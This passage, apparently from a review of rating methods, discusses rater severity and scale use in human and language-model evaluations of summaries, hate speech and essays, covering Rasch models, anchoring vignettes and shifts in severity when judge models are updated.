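Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater separate thresholds when they reanalysed OpenAI's summarisation data, which contain 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources. Most sources were language models, some of them trained with human feedback. The others included people and the first three sentences of each article.

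At least two people scored 371 of the summaries. Weighted kappa for these ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. On accuracy, the raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but kappa was only moderate because a large share of the scores were 7s, which produces many matches by chance.

As described earlier, a few raters were lenient or severe, and one severe rater, R10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the sources by average score and by estimated quality.

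T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest average score among the language models. Another model trained on examples came second, and the larger of the models trained with human feedback came third. After the correction for rater severity and thresholds, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the larger one's rise to its raters, who scored severely, and one of whom, R10, also avoided the ends of the scale. They conclude that a developer who relied on the raw averages might choose the wrong system.

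There are two reasons to treat the new ranking with caution. First, part of the change has nothing to do with raters, because a model the researchers fitted without using rater identity had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third to second. Second, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. If the same people scored every source, a severe rater would lower all the averages by similar amounts, so correcting for severity alone should hardly change the order.

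The researchers also fitted a separate Rasch model for each source, because they could not estimate a single model that included the source as a factor. Each model has its own zero point. If each sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, for example, it does not correct for a source having only harsh raters, and comparing estimated quality between sources can mislead. Separate models also leave little data for each estimate. Spread evenly over 15 raters and 19 sources, 6,312 ratings come to about 22 per combination, which the model has to use to estimate a severity and six thresholds.

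Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had no outside measure showing that the corrected ranking was closer to the truth, and they call the work a proof of concept. They also did not retrain a reward model. The ratings came from a test of finished systems on articles not used to train OpenAI's reward model, so the reanalysis shows how scale use can affect an evaluation, but not how correcting for it would affect training.

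How much correction helps training probably depends on who scored which responses. In HelpSteer2, the same person scored both responses to a prompt one after the other. That person's severity lowers both scores equally, so correcting for it would hardly change which response the reward model learns to prefer. Correcting for severity would matter more when different people score different responses to the same prompt, or when the developer uses rewards as absolute scores. Correcting for stretched scales could matter in all these cases.

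### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers often can't ask everyone to rate the same items, because each person is describing their own health or happiness. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed adding short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes, which every respondent rates on the same scale they use for themselves. In one of their examples, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs. The order reversed when the self-ratings were compared with the vignette ratings, because Chinese respondents had also rated the fictional people's say more generously.

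The same idea applies to model responses. Suppose every rater scores the same weak answer and the same good one. Ana gives them a 2 and a 4, and Ben gives them a 1 and a 3. If Ana then gives a new response a 4 and Ben gives it a 3, both have rated it equal to the good answer, so their scores agree after correcting for how each of them uses the scale.

With numerical scores, two fixed answers are also enough to estimate both a shift and a stretch. Suppose the answers have agreed values of 40 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rater gives them 50 and 70. This rater's scores follow the rule

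score = 30 + 0.5 × quality

so a score of 65 stands for a quality of 70. Licht and colleagues' calibration set corrected only a shift. Estimating the stretch too makes the result more sensitive to noise, since one careless score on a fixed answer changes the correction for everything else. A developer would want more than two.

The method makes two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale for the vignettes as they do for everything else. It fails if raters recognise the vignettes as a test and score them more carefully, or apply a stricter standard to real responses than to invented ones. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of quality in each vignette. It fails if the good vignette answer uses bullet points and one rater dislikes them. The method would then treat this dislike as severity and raise all of that rater's scores,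 including those for responses without bullet points.

Economists have applied a related method to well-being. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked more than 3,000 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same answer for everyone, so that differences in the answers would reflect how people use the scale. Scale use differed substantially between people and was related to their demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some conclusions about well-being but not others.

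Anchoring vignettes don't seem to have been tried yet with raters of model responses. These raters need them less than survey respondents do, because several people can score the same response, but nobody can score another person's happiness. Shared responses can therefore serve much of the same purpose as vignettes. A Rasch model that uses them also makes a version of the second assumption, since it treats each response as having the same quality for all raters.

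### Rescaling ratings from written explanations

Raters can also explain in words what they meant by a score. Wadhwa and colleagues had a language model use each rating and its written explanation to produce a score on a finer scale. They started with answers to questions about news articles. Eight crowd workers made about 12,600 judgements, with five judging each answer. A worker said whether the answer was complete or was missing minor, major or all information, then listed any missing sentences and explained the decision.

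Workers who gave the same reason sometimes chose different labels. In one case, several noticed that an answer had left out the possibility that Sherpas might not return, but they disagreed about whether the omission was major or minor. To place such judgements on a common scale, the researchers gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label and explanation, and a scoring rubric. The rubric deducted 5 to 30 points from 100 for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing something major.

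Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the workers' judgements, and the average of their scores served as the reference. The table gives the average distance from this reference, in points out of 100.

| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 for the four labels | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 with explanations, no rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
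| GPT-4 with explanations and rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Average of GPT-4's rubric scores for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

The full method had the smallest error overall, but most of the gain came from choosing better values for the labels. The last row gives every "missing minor" judgement a 78.6 and every "missing major" judgement a 50.9, whatever the worker wrote. Its overall error is only 0.3 points larger than the full method's, and it did better for "missing major". The explanations did help to order judgements within "missing minor", where GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts', compared with 0.05 without the rubric.

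Rescaling did not improve agreement between workers. The average rank correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues see this as a success, because they wanted finer scores that kept genuine differences of opinion. But since agreement did not improve, the method did not show that different readings of the labels had caused much of the disagreement.

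The design made such a finding unlikely. The researchers did not rescale judgements of "complete" or "missing all", which made up 85% of the labels, so differences in how workers read the endpoints stayed in the data. GPT-4's prompt also included the worker's label, and the rubric puts at least 10 points between a minor omission and a major one. If GPT-4 followed the labels, two workers who noticed the same missing sentence but labelled it differently would still have their judgements scored differently. Giving GPT-4 only the explanation would test whether the workers' words alone lead to closer scores.

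The experts also scored the completeness that the explanations implied rather than the actual completeness of the answers, so the smaller error shows that GPT-4 applied the rubric much as people do. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the method could help with RLHF, but they did not train a reward model on the rescaled scores.

Another way to turn words into numbers is to compare a text with one written example for each point on the scale and choose the points whose examples it most resembles. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, did this with survey answers written by a language model. Examples in everyday language matched the intended rating 29 percentage points more often than examples in formal survey language. In a test with 69 answers, this method gave the intended rating about two-thirds of the time, compared with 87% when a Claude model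 was asked directly. Vera Pichardo argues that direct rating compresses the variance of the errors, which was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for the comparison method. But a rater who makes fewer mistakes will also have a smaller error variance, so this figure alone doesn't show that the language model uses the scale badly.

### Do language models read the scale as people do?

Many developers now use language models as raters. One model can score every response, which removes differences between raters. But the model still has to turn its assessment into a point on the scale, and two models can differ in how they do this as much as two people can.

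Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on social media comments that people had already rated for hate speech. The form had ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from people's ratings, then used a Rasch model to estimate how severely each language model rated.

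All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they gave higher scores. A high score on this form marks a comment as hateful, so the models found hatefulness more readily and were stricter moderators in the everyday sense. Across a larger group of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general index of capability tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), and so to find hatefulness less readily.

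Severity did not account for all of the difference between the models and people. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their severity predicted, but they were generally less ready than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Based on examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models took the wording of the extreme questions more literally than people did. If so, the models and people interpreted the words differently, much as human raters do among themselves, and no single shift would align their ratings.

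The models' thresholds between answer options also did not rise in order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one option is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is. People had similar trouble with the options, and the creators of the form had merged the five options of the genocide question into two. The models still agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Raters can therefore agree well on a question even when one of its middle options is never the most likely answer.

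Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the models more severe, though the change was significant for only four. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of choosing a more hateful option over the one below it by 46%. People wrote the comments, so these results may not carry over to ratings of model responses.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight language models score 1,600 machine-written summaries on four criteria, and compared their scores with those of eight people. Separate Rasch models for the two groups gave estimates of summary quality that correlated at 0.37. Using only the larger language models and the three human experts raised the rank correlation to 0.69.

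The researchers then measured how far the ratings for each summary on each criterion were from the Rasch model's predictions. A large gap means that a group of raters gave scores that severity, difficulty and the shared thresholds can't explain. People and models mostly had large gaps on different summaries and criteria. The rank correlation between the two groups' gaps was only 0.09 when each criterion counted separately, and 0.18 for whole summaries. Models had more trouble with factual consistency, and people with coherence.

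This might mean that people and models find different summaries hard to judge, but it could also partly reflect scale use. All raters within each group shared one set of thresholds, so any stretching or compression by individual raters ends up in the remainder. The software also forced the thresholds into order, so they could not show the pattern that Sachdeva and Boudol found. Random noise in the ratings also lowers the correlation.

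### When the rater is updated

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a model by correlation alone would not notice the 219-point difference between the most lenient and most severe models.

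On four sets of English essays, the most lenient and most severe of 11 models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The two trained people who scored each set differed by about 1% on average. A group of 11 is more likely than a pair to include an extreme rater, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the models.

Severity also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guides, the models' order from lenient to severe changed considerably with the English guide but very little with the Portuguese one. A correction estimated with one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

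The models seemed to compress the scale as well. On the Brazilian essays, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern would appear even without compression, because the essays with the highest human scores include some whose scores were too high by chance. To check, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other person's. The compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last.

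Updates to the models changed their severity too.

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli accessed the models through one hosting service, so changes in how the service ran them may have contributed. If a developer scored an old model's answers with Sonnet 4.5 and a new model's answers with Sonnet 4.6, a reward model could learn to penalise whatever distinguishes the new answers, as in the earlier bullet-point example.

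Sunkavalli also tested corrections based on essays with human scores. With no correction, the models' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average error on 100 essays lowered this to 160, and using only 10 essays gave 167. Correcting for stretch as well gave 154, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible correction, which matched the whole distribution of scores, did worse, at 178, because it overfitted the 100 essays.

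Most of the error therefore did not come from a constant shift or an even stretch. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human graders but failed with one severe model. Correcting for the model's severity reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then passed with the model after failing with human graders. Averaging several of the model's scores for the same essay gave a steadier result, but not one closer to the human score. The human scores also contain errors, which account for some of the remaining gap.

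Detecting a change in severity was easier than correcting individual scores. If both versions of a model score the same 20 essays, a simple statistical test would detect four of the five changes in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change would take about 100 essays. A developer who rates responses with a language model could keep a similar set of responses and rescore it before each update.
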